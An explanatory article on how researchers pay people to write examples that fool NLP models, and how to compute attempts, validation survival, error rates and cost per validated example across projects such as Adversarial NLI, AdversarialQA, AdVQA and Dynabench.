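# Cost per validated fooling example in human adversarial data collection

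## How people are paid to write examples that fool a model

In human adversarial data collection, researchers gather training and test examples for AI models by paying people, called writers here, to compose inputs that one particular model gets wrong. This target model runs live while the writers work. Other people, the validators, then check that the mistake was the model's and not the writer's. An input that passes this check is a validated fooling example. The cost per validated fooling example is the total spending on the collection divided by the number of these examples. The spending includes pay, bonuses, and the pilot studies and screening tests that many projects run before the main work begins.

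Anyone budgeting for training data needs to know the cost per validated fooling example, since pay per sentence or per hour gives little idea of what a usable example will cost. Other people treat this cost as a sign of robustness, because a model is presumably better if writers need more tries and more hours to fool it. Meta AI took roughly this view in *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), arguing that how easily people fool a model indicates its quality better than a score on a fixed test does. Using the cost to judge robustness is riskier than using it to budget, because it also depends on how the organisers set the task and what they pay for.

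### One task from start to finish

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, hired writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each writer saw a short passage and one of three target labels, and had to write a sentence that fitted the label. The labels were for sentences that are "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect", or neither, given the passage.

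One passage defines a melee weapon as any weapon used in direct hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was "definitely incorrect", and the writer typed, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The target model classed the sentence as definitely correct, so the writer had a claimed success and only had to add a short note on why the sentence was incorrect or why the model was wrong.

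If the model had chosen the right label, the writer would have tried again with the same passage and label. Each submitted sentence is one attempt. After every attempt, the screen showed the probability that the model gave to each label, so a writer who saw the right label drop from 95% to 60% would know which wording to push further. The task stopped when the model erred or the writer ran out of attempts. The limit was five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. A round is one cycle of collecting examples, retraining the target model on them, and replacing the old model with the new one.

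The melee sentence then went to two validators. One chose "definitely incorrect" and the other chose the neutral label. The neutral label was reasonable, since a passage that contrasts two kinds of weapon does not quite state that one kind is useless for the other's job. A third validator agreed with the writer, which made the sentence a validated fooling example. If two validators had agreed on a different label, it would have replaced the writer's, and the sentence would have been used only as training data. Nie and colleagues discarded sentences on which nobody agreed.

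They also kept the attempts that failed to fool the model as training data, without checking them. The cost per validated fooling example includes all the money paid for these failed attempts, even though that money bought training data.

### The two tasks behind most of the figures

The melee example is from natural language inference (NLI), in which a model must decide whether a passage entails a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Some collections use fewer labels. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) merged "contradicts" and "leaves open" into one label because people often disagree about which one applies.

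The other common task is extractive question answering. The writer reads a passage, writes a question about it and highlights the answer in the passage. The target model marks its own answer in the same passage, and software compares the two. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used a word-overlap score called F1. If P is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the writer's, and R is the share of words in the writer's answer that also occur in the model's, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The model won if its score was above 40%.

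The threshold allows for small differences between answers. If the writer marks "New York" and the model marks "New York City", P is 2/3, R is 1 and the score works out at 80%, so the model wins. Longer answers from the model are penalised more heavily. If the writer marks one word and the model marks five words that include it, the score works out at only 33%, and the writer gets a claimed success even though the model found the right part of the text.

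When a claimed success is invalid, the usual cause in NLI is a debatable label, while in question answering it may be a badly marked span or a question with two good answers. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) caution in *Dynabench* that error rates are not necessarily comparable between tasks, since the interfaces and target models also differ.

Validation rules also vary, and they directly affect the price. Wallace and colleagues hid the writer's label from three validators and kept the example if all three agreed. If they disagreed, two more validators voted, and the example needed four votes out of five. In *Beat the AI*, a question passed if at least one of three validators gave an answer matching the writer's, and only the development and test questions were checked this way. This rule seems much more lenient, but the validators' task was also harder, because they had to find the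 right words in a passage unaided rather than choose between two labels.

### Must-fool and bonus designs

Collections also differ in what a writer has to do to finish. In a must-fool design, the writer keeps going until the model fails or a limit on tries runs out. *Adversarial NLI* worked this way, and so did *Beat the AI*, where a single paid task called for up to five questions that beat the model. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) used the same design for questions about photographs. Its writers finished at the first success or after ten tries, and could skip an image after three failures. Skipping probably tilts the collection towards images on which the model is easy to fool.

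In a bonus design, the organisers accept and pay for every attempt, and pay extra for those that fool the model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, paid $0.75 for five questions plus $0.15 for each one the model got wrong, so a writer who fooled it every time earned $1.50. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) used a larger bonus relative to base pay. Writers earned $0.20 per question and another $0.50 if the model got it wrong and an expert confirmed the question.

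If the bonus is paid only after validators confirm the example, as in Wallace and colleagues' NLI study, a writer gains nothing by marking a wrong answer as right. Kaushik and colleagues based the bonus on the model's error alone, so a mislabelled question earned as much as a clever one, at least in the short run. To guard against this, they checked about a fifth of the questions and discarded all of a writer's work if a fifth or more of that writer's checked questions were faulty.

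In a bonus design, writers can complete the task even if the attempts they submit fail to fool the model. Extra pay for success is not enough to make a scheme a bonus design, since *Adversarial NLI* also paid a bonus for validated successes.

The same writers facing the same model would give different yields under the two designs, and the stopping rule explains less of this than one might expect. Suppose that every attempt has a 10% chance of fooling the model, whatever the writer does. A must-fool task with a limit of ten tries then ends in a success 65% of the time and takes 6.5 attempts on average. A bonus task of five attempts produces half a success on average. The yield per task differs, but per attempt it is 10% in both designs. (The 10% is invented and the rest is calculation.)

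The yield per attempt changes only if writers behave differently, and the payment designs give them reason to. In a bonus design, a writer can type an easy question, collect the base pay and move on, and extra effort may not earn the bonus. In a must-fool design, an easy question earns the writer nothing, though they can try again. The writer also stays with one passage and sees how the model responds to each change of wording, which should make later attempts more effective. A bonus design can produce some of this effect too. Wallace and colleagues asked for ten sentences per passage so that writers would get to know the model's behaviour, and found that the examples became harder.

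There is some direct evidence that the choice of design matters. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) reports a question-answering collection with a bonus and notes that the bonus rewarded writers only for trying to beat the model. Each example took longer to write than it did with no model to beat, but the difference was smaller than in studies where writers had to win. Success rates also suggest that design matters. Writers beat a RoBERTa model 44.0% of the time in *Beat the AI*, compared with 20.7% for a similarly trained RoBERTa under the bonus scheme of *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*. This comparison is loose because the writers were different people and only the 20.7% figure counts successes after validation.

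### The projects and their target models

*Adversarial NLI*, from 2019, collected about 169,000 examples over three rounds. Writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round, then groups of RoBERTa models trained on data from earlier rounds. BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers adapted to one task at a time.

*Beat the AI* (2020) produced AdversarialQA, a dataset of 36,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. A third of the questions target BiDAF, an older and weaker kind of network, a third target BERT-Large, and a third target RoBERTa-Large. All three models were trained on SQuAD, a standard question set.

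In September 2020, Facebook's AI group, now Meta AI, opened Dynabench, a web platform for collecting examples that fool models in NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Kiela and colleagues report that by 2021, the model people tried to fool in question answering was a RoBERTa model trained on both SQuAD and AdversarialQA, and the NLI target combined two models with different architectures.

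Models have since improved so much that stumping one often takes a specialist. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) drew its questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

These expert collections still use a rule close to the must-fool rule, with different thresholds. Phan and colleagues sent a short-answer question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it. They attracted contributors with prizes and co-authorship, whereas earlier projects had paid piece rates. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematics questions, accepts a question if at most three of five current models solve it.

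Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had business specialists write open-ended questions, each with a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. The specialists revised their work until Claude Haiku 4.5, a current Anthropic model, met no more than 60% of the checklist on average, which took about 30 attempts per question. This figure should be compared cautiously with the older ones, because an attempt could be a rewrite of the checklist rather than the question. A second model did the grading, so some of the 30 attempts may have made the marking stricter.

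### Three prices from one collection

The cost per example depends heavily on the choice of denominator, as a hypothetical collection shows. Writers make 1,000 attempts at $0.40 each. The target model disagrees with the writer on 200 of them, and validators check those 200 at $0.50 each and confirm 100. With no other expenses, the total cost is $500, which is $0.50 per attempt, $2.50 per example on which the model disagreed with the writer, or $5 per validated example.

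| $500 divided by | Number | Price of each |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | $0.50 |
| Claimed successes | 200 | $2.50 |
| Validated fooling examples | 100 | $5.00 |

All three prices are correct, but for a buyer who wants validated fooling examples, quoting the first as "the cost per example" is wrong by a factor of ten.

The ratios between the rows have names. The claimed fooling rate is the share of attempts on which the model disagrees with the writer before any check, here 20%. The survival share is the share of those claims that validators confirm, here 50%. Multiplying them gives the validated model error rate, or vMER, which Kiela and colleagues define as validated errors divided by all examples collected. Here it is 10%, and dividing the cost per attempt by it gives the price in the last row:

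cost per validated fooling example = cost per attempt / (claimed fooling rate × survival share)

If the organisers write clearer instructions and validators now confirm 150 of the 200 claims, the cost per validated example falls to $3.33, although the target model is as robust as before. If the organisers instead retrain the model, writers might claim only 100 successes, and validators might confirm half of them. The total cost would then fall to $450 because validators have fewer claims to check, but each of the 50 validated fooling examples would cost $9.00.

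## The share of attempts that fool the model and survive validation

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (AdVQA), the collection of questions about photographs, is a convenient place to start because Sheng and colleagues published the count at each stage. Their writers made 75,669 attempts and claimed 33,074 successes, and validators confirmed 28,522 of those. These counts give all three rates:

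- claimed fooling rate = 33,074 / 75,669 = 43.71%
- survival share = 28,522 / 33,074 = 86.2%
- vMER = 28,522 / 75,669 = 37.69%

The vMER is the product of the other two rates only if all three counts come from the same attempts. Researchers often validate only part of a collection, in which case the product is an estimate for the rest.

A low vMER can mean a strong model or weak writers. Kiela and colleagues use it to judge models, while Bartolo and colleagues, in *Models in the Loop*, use the same fraction to judge the writers' effectiveness. Nie and colleagues treat the error rate as a measure of the model only on the assumption that writer quality and passage difficulty stay constant. That is a strong assumption. In a small question-answering study on Dynabench, *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), one person writing alone fooled the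 model with none of the questions in the first session and 61% of them in the fourth. Practice presumably explains much of the rise.

### What counts as fooling the model

In Adversarial NLI, an attempt counts as a success if the model's label differs from the one assigned to the writer. The writer may misunderstand the assigned label, so an attempt also counts as a success when the sentence doesn't fit that label and the model classifies it correctly.

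In the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues also trained several versions of the model from different random starting points and drew one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single version. A sentence had to fool only the version drawn. When Nie and colleagues later ran these models on the finished test sentences, all of them validated fooling examples, the models labelled about 20% correctly. Guessing would have scored 33%, so the versions shared most of their weaknesses, but roughly one example in five depended on which version was drawn.

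In AdversarialQA, the model loses if its answer has an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the writer's answer, of 40% or less. A model that marks the writer's whole answer plus extra words therefore loses only if its answer is at least four times as long as the writer's. If the writer marks "heavy rain", the model loses with "three days of heavy rain and strong winds", which scores exactly 40%, but wins with "days of heavy rain and strong winds".

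The same threshold can hide real errors. If the right answer is "Henry VIII" and the model marks "Henry VII", half the words in each answer match, so F1 is 50% and the software scores a win for the model. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* attributes most of its false successes and missed successes to F1 scoring. Validators can remove false successes, but nobody rechecks questions scored as wins for the model, so the claimed fooling rate misses some real errors.

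In AdVQA, the writer judged whether the target model's answer was wrong. The model, MoViE+MCAN, had won a visual question answering competition in 2020 and answered each question in a word or two. Software could not check the writer's judgment because the writer supplied no answer at this stage to compare with the model's. A reported success ended the task, so writers had some reason to call a debatable answer wrong. Validation in AdVQA therefore means that other people agreed the model was wrong, which is slightly different from confirming the writer's intended answer.

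### What the validators have to agree on

Like Adversarial NLI, AdVQA has two validators vote and a third break ties, but their task is different. They see the model's answer and judge whether it is correct and whether the question is valid, meaning that the picture is necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because people can answer it without the picture.

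AdversarialQA required only one matching answer out of three. For sentiment analysis, *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had five people label whether each sentence expressed a positive opinion, a negative opinion or none, and a label needed three votes.

Suppose that each validator independently agrees with the writer 80% of the time on a sound but tricky example and 30% of the time on a faulty one. The table below gives the chance that each kind of example passes under these rules and, for comparison, under Wallace and colleagues' stricter NLI rule. Both percentages are invented, and the table's figures are calculated from them.

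| Votes needed | Collection | Sound example passes | Faulty example passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | AdversarialQA | 99% | 66% |
| Three of five | DynaSent | 94% | 16% |
| Two, with a third person if the first two split | Adversarial NLI, AdVQA | 90% | 22% |
| Three of three, or failing that four of five | Wallace and colleagues | 76% | 4% |

DynaSent's rule does better than Adversarial NLI's in both columns, but it takes five judgements per sentence, compared with an average of about 2.3. With the same number of judgements, a project can reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Assuming that validators make mistakes independently is also optimistic, because if a sentence misleads most readers, extra validators will repeat the mistake.

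The 66% in the top row probably overstates how lenient AdversarialQA was, because a validator who has to find a phrase in a passage will rarely choose a plainly wrong answer by accident. The rule is more likely to let through a question with two defensible answers, since one validator out of three may well choose the writer's. It also discards good questions that are too hard for three people without special knowledge, a loss that *Beat the AI* acknowledges. A stricter rule would have discarded many more of them, since a randomly chosen validator gave exactly the writer's answer only 58.7% of the time on the finished test questions aimed at RoBERTa.

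The one-of-three check covered only the 2,000 development and test questions out of 12,000 for each target model. For the rest, Bartolo and colleagues spot-checked each writer's work. The number of tasks they reviewed rose slowly with output, from six of a writer's first ten to 11 of a hundred. They disqualified any writer whose success rate in these checks fell below 80% and discarded all of that writer's work. Spot checks remove bad writers more reliably than bad questions, because a careful writer's occasional mistakes stay in the training data.

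Adversarial NLI seems to have let through few bad examples. An expert reviewed 500 development sentences from each round and flagged 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable. No similar estimate exists for the good sentences lost. They would mostly be sentences whose label is correct but depends on a subtle inference that two ordinary readers miss. Some would have stayed in the training data under the wrong label, since two validators could overrule the writer.

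AdVQA's validators were more permissive than its 86% survival share might suggest. After validation, Sheng and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from other people, who could also choose "unanswerable". That was the most common answer to questions that didn't call for a yes, a no or a number, and always giving it would have scored about 9%. The target model scored about 10% on the finished questions, although its score should have been close to zero because the questions were chosen for having fooled it. Some of the later answerers evidently agreed with the model. On questions where people agreed completely, its score fell to about 0.1%.

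A project can also repair a disputed example instead of discarding it. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, hired 20 trained annotators to write messages that a hate speech detector would misclassify. In the first round, a second annotator checked each message, including those that failed to fool the model. Annotators marked 1,011 messages as incorrect and sent them to experts, who excluded 385 and kept the other 626 after settling the label or making small changes to the text. Repair raises the share of examples that survive validation, but it takes expert time, and an edited message may no longer fool the model.

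### Yields of four collections

The table below combines all rounds of Adversarial NLI. For AdversarialQA, it includes only the questions aimed at RoBERTa, the strongest of the three target models. An asterisk marks a value calculated from published figures.

| Collection and target model | Attempts | Claimed fooling rate | Survival share | vMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI (2019), BERT-Large, then groups of RoBERTa models | 169,265 | 18.54% | 51%* | 9.52% |
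| AdversarialQA (2020), RoBERTa-Large | – | 44.0% | 82.63% | 36%* |
| AdVQA (2021), MoViE+MCAN | 75,669 | 43.71% | 86%* | 37.69% |
| DynaSent, second round (2020), RoBERTa | 19,975 | – | – | about 19% |

The AdversarialQA row is the least certain. The 82.63% is the share of development and test questions that at least one validator could answer, and the 36% assumes that the unvalidated training questions were valid at the same rate. Spot checks may have kept them close to that rate, but nobody measured it. The survival share would also have been lower, with the same writers and model, if validation had required two matching answers out of three instead of one.

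Sheng and colleagues compare their validated rate with the 9.52% of Adversarial NLI and conclude that models are much easier to fool about pictures than in NLI. Their rate is roughly four times as high. By calculation, a factor of about 2.4 comes from the claimed fooling rate and about 1.7 from the survival share, since validators confirmed 86% of claims in their collection and 51% in Adversarial NLI. So a good part of the gap arises after the model has answered. The validators also had different tasks, and it is probably easier to agree that a model has misread the brand of a television than to agree on whether a passage contradicts a sentence or leaves it open.

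Adversarial NLI's survival share is also low because writers' own labelling mistakes count among the claimed successes. Suppose writers mislabel 5% of their attempts. If the model makes real errors on another 20%, the claimed fooling rate is 25%, and perfect validators would confirm 80% of the claims. If the model makes real errors on only 5%, the claimed fooling rate is 10%, and perfect validators would confirm half, because the writers' mistakes make up a larger share of the claims. This puts projects with strong target models at a disadvantage, and Adversarial NLI's survival share did fall after the first round.

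DynaSent's 19% needs separate treatment because a sentence can count as a model error even if the validators' label is not the one the writer intended. Writers chose a label and tried to write a sentence that the model would label differently. Validators then labelled the sentence afresh, and Potts and colleagues compared the model's label with the validators' majority label. For example, the model classed "This concept is really cool in name only" as positive, but three of the five validators chose negative, so it counted as a model error.

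Potts and colleagues suggest three reasons for the low yield. The model was hard to fool, and many writers used up all their tries. Some writers seemed confused about the goal and entered sentences that the model handled correctly. Others wrote sentences with mixed feelings, such as "I cook my caribbean food and it was okay", which the model labeled positive and three validators labeled mixed. The model had no "mixed" label, so these sentences could not count as errors on its three labels. By calculation, 17% of all the sentences were validated as mixed and another 11% had no majority label, so more than a quarter had no usable label, whether or not they had fooled the model.

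### Dynabench's 2021 error rates

Kiela and colleagues published a validated model error rate (vMER) for each of Dynabench's first four tasks, and later writers might use these figures as typical yields. The third column below gives the number of validated errors calculated from each rate, and the last column gives what the original projects reported about almost the same examples.

| Task | Examples and vMER on Dynabench | Implied validated errors | Original project |
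|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 170,294 at 33.24% | 56,606 | 169,265 examples, vMER 9.52% |
| Question answering | 36,406 at 33.74% | 12,283 | 36,000 questions, all of which beat their target model |
| Sentiment | 19,975 at 35.00% | 6,991 | 19,975 sentences, vMER about 19% |
| Hate speech | 41,255 at 43.90% | 18,111 | 41,255 messages, about 15,000 of them altered versions of other messages |

The NLI rate is inconsistent with the number of examples listed with it. Dynabench took over the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, which contain about 16,100 validated errors, and had added only about 1,000 examples in a fourth. Even if every new example were a validated error, the overall rate would be only 10%. Looser validation would not explain the difference, because counting every claimed success from the first three rounds, confirmed or not, gives only 19%. Averaging the four rounds' rates does not explain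 it either, because the fourth round's rate would have to be 98%.

The denominators must therefore differ. If Kiela and colleagues counted roughly the same validated errors as Nie and colleagues, they divided them by about 50,000 examples, not 170,294. They do not explain which examples these were. They also report that the validated rate in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI was below one in ten, which is consistent with the 9.52% figure but not the 33.24%.

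Question answering has a similar problem. *Beat the AI* kept only questions that beat the model, so nearly all of its 36,406 examples were claimed successes. Validators checked 6,000 of them. The validated share is at most 18% if only checked questions count and more than 80% if the unchecked ones were about as good, neither of which is close to 33.74%.

The sentiment figures may differ because they count errors differently. Adding the 17% of sentences that validators called mixed to the 19% on which the model was wrong gives about 36%, close to Dynabench's 35.00%. The model could not answer "mixed", so a strict count would treat every such sentence as an error. This is a guess based on the arithmetic, but it would explain most of the gap.

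The 43.90% rate for hate speech is a poor guide to how often live attempts succeed. From the second round on, about half of the messages were small alterations of existing ones, meant to turn a hateful message into a harmless one or the reverse. In at least the second round, Vidgen and colleagues had annotators write these alterations without access to the model, so the alterations were not attempts in the usual sense.

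Dividing Adversarial NLI's cost per attempt by 33.24% instead of 9.52% would understate the cost of a validated fooling example by a factor of 3.5.

### Validation with more people and more expertise

A validator's vote settles whether an answer is right, but not whether people find the question easier than models do, which many buyers of adversarial examples want to know. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) address this in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* with AdvScore, a measure based on the answers of many people and several models to the same questions.

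AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a skill β for each person or model, and a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ for each question. The probability of a correct answer is σ(γ(β − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The higher γ is, the more sharply that chance rises with skill. When γ is near zero, skill hardly matters, as with "What is a capital of Georgia?", where a well-informed person may be marked wrong for answering either Atlanta or Tbilisi.

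The score for one question is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. The discount δ measures how much success probabilities differ among the most skilled people, since disagreement among experts is a sign of a badly posed question. The bonus κ is higher for questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. It is an integral over all levels of skill, which for this model simplifies to κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

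A negative margin makes the score negative, however well the question separates good answerers from bad ones. This happened to two of the four datasets Sung and colleagues tested. Bamboogle, a set of general knowledge questions, scored −0.21, and FM2, a set of claims to be judged true or false, scored −0.07. Every item in both datasets may have a correct answer, but by 2024 skilled models were more likely than skilled people to give it.

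Sung and colleagues' own trivia questions scored highest, at 0.31. Expert writers produced 399 questions in a 2023 competition, working against models that included DistilBERT and T5. An editor revised and filtered them, and eight teams of trivia experts then played tournaments of 30 questions each, or 240 in total if none appeared twice. Sung and colleagues removed questions that the players criticised, which left 182, or 46% of those written. This figure may understate the survival share, because the tournaments had limited places and may have left out some sound questions. The method also needs far more labour than a vote. The project gathered 1,839 human answers, about ten for each finished question, and Sung and colleagues list the reliance on expert answers as a limitation.

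Professional reviewers can also tighten validation. For *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) collected "stumper" sentences in 30 languages to test whether models can recognise grammatical errors. Three professional linguists per language wrote sentences that were either correct or contained one indisputable error. A sentence qualified if at least two of five models misjudged it. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1, which are capable but not their makers' best. In one Finnish example, the writer used "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan", and three models accepted it.

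The other two linguists for the language then reviewed each sentence, and either could reject it. Under the assumptions used earlier, this review would pass only 64% of sound examples and 9% of faulty ones, but about 83% of the sentences passed. Professionals who can consult a language's official rules probably agree on a sound sentence much more than 80% of the time. They could also see each other's verdicts, which would raise agreement further, but not which models a sentence had fooled.

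| Stage of *M-GATE*, per language | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Written and able to fool at least two models | at least 150 |
| Valid after review | roughly 110–140 |
| Kept for the test | 100 |

Burkert and colleagues paid only for sentences that fooled enough models, and they recognise that this rewarded linguists for submitting doubtful ones. The 83% survival share after review is comparable to those of the older question-answering collections, though the standard was much stricter. It excludes the linguists' unsuccessful attempts to fool the models, so it cannot be converted into a vMER. Burkert and colleagues then cut the valid sentences to 100, 50 with errors and 50 without, choosing mainly those that had fooled the most models. This last cut had little to do with validity, so a cost per finished test item would include payments for valid sentences that were not used.

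*FrontierScience* (2026), a set of science questions written by experts, allowed more discussion. A writer and an expert reviewer who disagreed could talk it over, and the question was dropped only if they could not agree. The organisers also discarded some tasks that OpenAI's internal models had solved. As in *M-GATE*, the published set is much smaller than the collection, with 100 of more than 500 short-answer questions and 60 of more than 200 research questions. Most of the others had not failed validation but were kept private so that the organisers could detect whether later models had seen the public ones.

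*Humanity's Last Exam* has the clearest count of attempts against recent models. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 fooled the leading models of the time. This claimed fooling rate of about 19% is almost the same as Adversarial NLI's, although the writers were academic experts and the models were far stronger. The 2,500 public questions are 19% of those 13,000 and less than 4% of all attempts. Both percentages are minimums for the share that survived validation, because there is also a private set and reviewers applied standards beyond correctness, such as whether a quick internet search would reveal the answer.

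## Attempts and working time per validated fooling example

Phan and colleagues logged both failed and successful attempts for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Dividing the total by the number of public questions gives about 28 attempts per question. Other projects publish the average number of tries that led to a success, which is usually much smaller and doesn't measure the total effort per example.

### Two ways to count effort

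Suppose three writers each work on one passage, with a limit of ten attempts. One fools the model on the second attempt, another on the fourth, and the third fails after all ten. The success-only average is three attempts. But the organisers paid for all 16 attempts, so the cost should be calculated from the full effort per success, which is eight attempts.

The two figures diverge as the target model gets harder to fool. The table below shows calculated values, assuming a limit of ten tries and the same chance of success on every try.

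| Chance that a try succeeds | Success-only average | Full effort per success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 tries | 3.3 attempts |
| 10% | 4.6 tries | 10 attempts |
| 1% | 5.4 tries | 100 attempts |

No success can take more than ten tries, so the average number of tries, taken over successful tasks only, hardly rises even when successes become ten times rarer. This average leaves out tasks that end in failure, which take up the extra effort, and the tries behind any claimed success that validators later reject.

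### The tries behind Adversarial NLI

Across all rounds of Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues report a mean of 5.7 tries and 282.9 seconds, with medians of 3 tries and 156.3 seconds. However, only 9.52% of attempts became validated fooling examples, or 10.5 attempts per example (1 / 0.0952).

The explanation depends on what the 5.7 is an average of, and the paper's wording varies. The results table gives tries and time as "mean/median per verified ex.", and an appendix chart shows the "number of tries for each good verified example". Both phrases describe an average over successes only. But the main text defines tries as "attempts made for each context until a model error was found", or until the writer reached the limit. That definition includes failed tasks and does not mention validation.

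The table's heading probably describes the reported 5.7 better than the definition in the main text, which doesn't fit the numbers. A task ends at the first model error, so there must be at least as many tasks as claimed successes. With a claimed fooling rate of 18.54%, writers made 5.4 attempts per claimed success, so the average per task cannot be higher than 5.4.

On that reading, about 185 of every 1,000 attempts would be claimed successes, and validators would confirm 95 of those. At 5.7 tries each, the 95 validated examples would take about 543 attempts. The other 457 would belong to tasks that produced no validated example, either because validators rejected the sentence or because the writer ran out of tries.

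The 90 rejected sentences probably account for most of the 457 remaining attempts. At 5.7 attempts each, they would have needed 514, so they must have taken slightly fewer attempts on average than the accepted ones. This is plausible because a writer who misunderstands the label can "fool" a correct model on the first try.

The limit on tries is another reason to doubt the reported averages. In the first round, the limit was five, and the reported mean is 3.4 with a median of 2. With that limit and median, the mean cannot exceed 3.5, and a mean of 3.4 would require at least 40% of the validated examples to have come on the fifth and last try, which is hard to believe. Nie and colleagues may have added up tries from several tasks on the same passage, in which case the 5.7 already includes some of the failures. This would not affect the 10.5, which depends only on the validated rate.

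### Means, medians and the budget

Chance alone would put the mean number of tries above the median. If every try had the same 17.5% chance of success and writers could try without limit, the mean would be 5.7 tries and the median four, because a few long runs of failure raise the mean but not the median. Differences between writers and between passages spread the distribution further, and working times probably also include pauses.

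The mean is the right figure for a budget, because multiplying it by the number of examples gives the total. The median is more useful for telling a writer how long a task usually takes. The published mean of 282.9 seconds is still too low for a budget, since it covers only the successes. Dividing it by 5.7 attempts gives about 50 seconds per attempt. If failed attempts took equally long, 10.5 attempts would take 521 seconds, or nearly nine minutes.

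| Basis for Adversarial NLI | Seconds per validated example | Writers' hours for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Median, successes only | 156.3 | 43 |
| Mean, successes only | 282.9 | 79 |
| All attempts (calculated) | 521 | 145 |

A project that budgeted from the median would run out of money before a third of its examples were written. The 521 seconds could be somewhat too high or too low, for example because a writer reads the passage only once, so tasks with few tries take longer per try. None of these figures includes the validators' time.

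The same problem arises in *Models in the Loop*, where Bartolo and colleagues collected questions in 2021 against an ELECTRA model, a stronger successor to BERT. Dividing the median time per question, 61.5 seconds, by the vMER of 1.86% gives an estimate of about 3,300 seconds per validated fooling example. The paper's own figure is 4,863 seconds, almost 50% higher, probably because slow questions raise the total time but not the median.

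### AdVQA and AdversarialQA

For questions about photographs, Sheng and colleagues report that finding a validated fooling example took a mean of 5.25 tries and 226 seconds, and a median of 4 tries and 167 seconds. They describe these as the tries needed before such an example was found, so these figures also seem to leave out cases where no example was found.

These figures conflict with the total of 75,669 used to calculate AdVQA's fooling rates. At 5.25 tries each, the 28,522 validated questions alone would have taken about 150,000 tries, twice the supposed number of attempts, so one of the two numbers must count something else. Plausibly, 75,669 is the number of finished tasks, in each of which a writer worked on an image until they claimed a success or gave up. The vMER of 37.69% would then be a share of tasks, not attempts.

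If rejected claims took as many attempts as confirmed ones, and people who gave up made between three and ten attempts (the points at which they could skip or stop), each validated question took between 11 and 21 attempts. The vMER per attempt would then be roughly 5–9%, no higher than in Adversarial NLI, and Sheng and colleagues' conclusion that models are much easier to fool about pictures would no longer follow. These estimates depend on a guess about what the total counts, but the published numbers cannot both be right as labelled.

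AdversarialQA is easier to convert because Bartolo and colleagues timed whole tasks in *Beat the AI*, including failed attempts. A task against RoBERTa took 686.4 seconds on average. If every task produced five successes, each claimed success took 137 seconds, and dividing by the survival share of 82.63% gives 166 seconds per validated question. This is a minimum, because the figure would rise to 208 seconds if writers managed only four successes per task. Time spent on abandoned tasks would also add to it.

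The table below brings the three collections together. Everything in its last two columns is calculated.

| Collection and target model | Published mean | Time per attempt | Writing time per validated example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI (2019), BERT-Large, then groups of RoBERTa models | 282.9 s per validated example | 50 s | 521 s |
| AdversarialQA (2020), RoBERTa-Large | 686.4 s per task | at least 60 s | at least 166 s |
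| AdVQA (2021), MoViE+MCAN | 226.2 s per validated example | 43 s | 455–906 s, if the total counts tasks |

An attempt took about a minute or slightly less in all three, although the writing tasks were quite different. The large differences in the last column therefore come mainly from the number of attempts. This pattern holds for crowdworkers paid by the piece, who have good reason to work quickly.

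### A team that timed itself

Writers without time pressure can spend far longer on each attempt. In 2022, a workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC) held a contest in which teams tried to fool a question-answering model on Dynabench. Each team submitted 100 questions, and the team with the highest validated model error rate (vMER) won (DADC Workshop, *The DADC Shared Task*, 2022). Teams could practise on the model as often as they liked beforehand, and the time they took did not affect their score.

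One team recorded its hours and published them in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. Its three members had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They wrote about half of the questions alone and the rest together in groups of two or three. For each group size g, they calculated the working time per success as

E(g) = (t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + … + tₖaₖ) / N

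Here t is the length of a session, a is the number of people in it, k is the number of sessions and N is the total number of successes. An hour-long session with two people counts as two hours of work. The working time per success includes time spent on failed questions but not on practice. The last column of the table is the working time divided by the number of people.

| People in the session | Questions | Successes | Working time per success | Clock time per success |
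|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 49 | 21 | 25 min 37 s | 25 min 37 s |
| Two | 37 | 19 | 46 min 17 s | 23 min 9 s |
| Three | 14 | 5 | 1 h 13 min | about 25 min |

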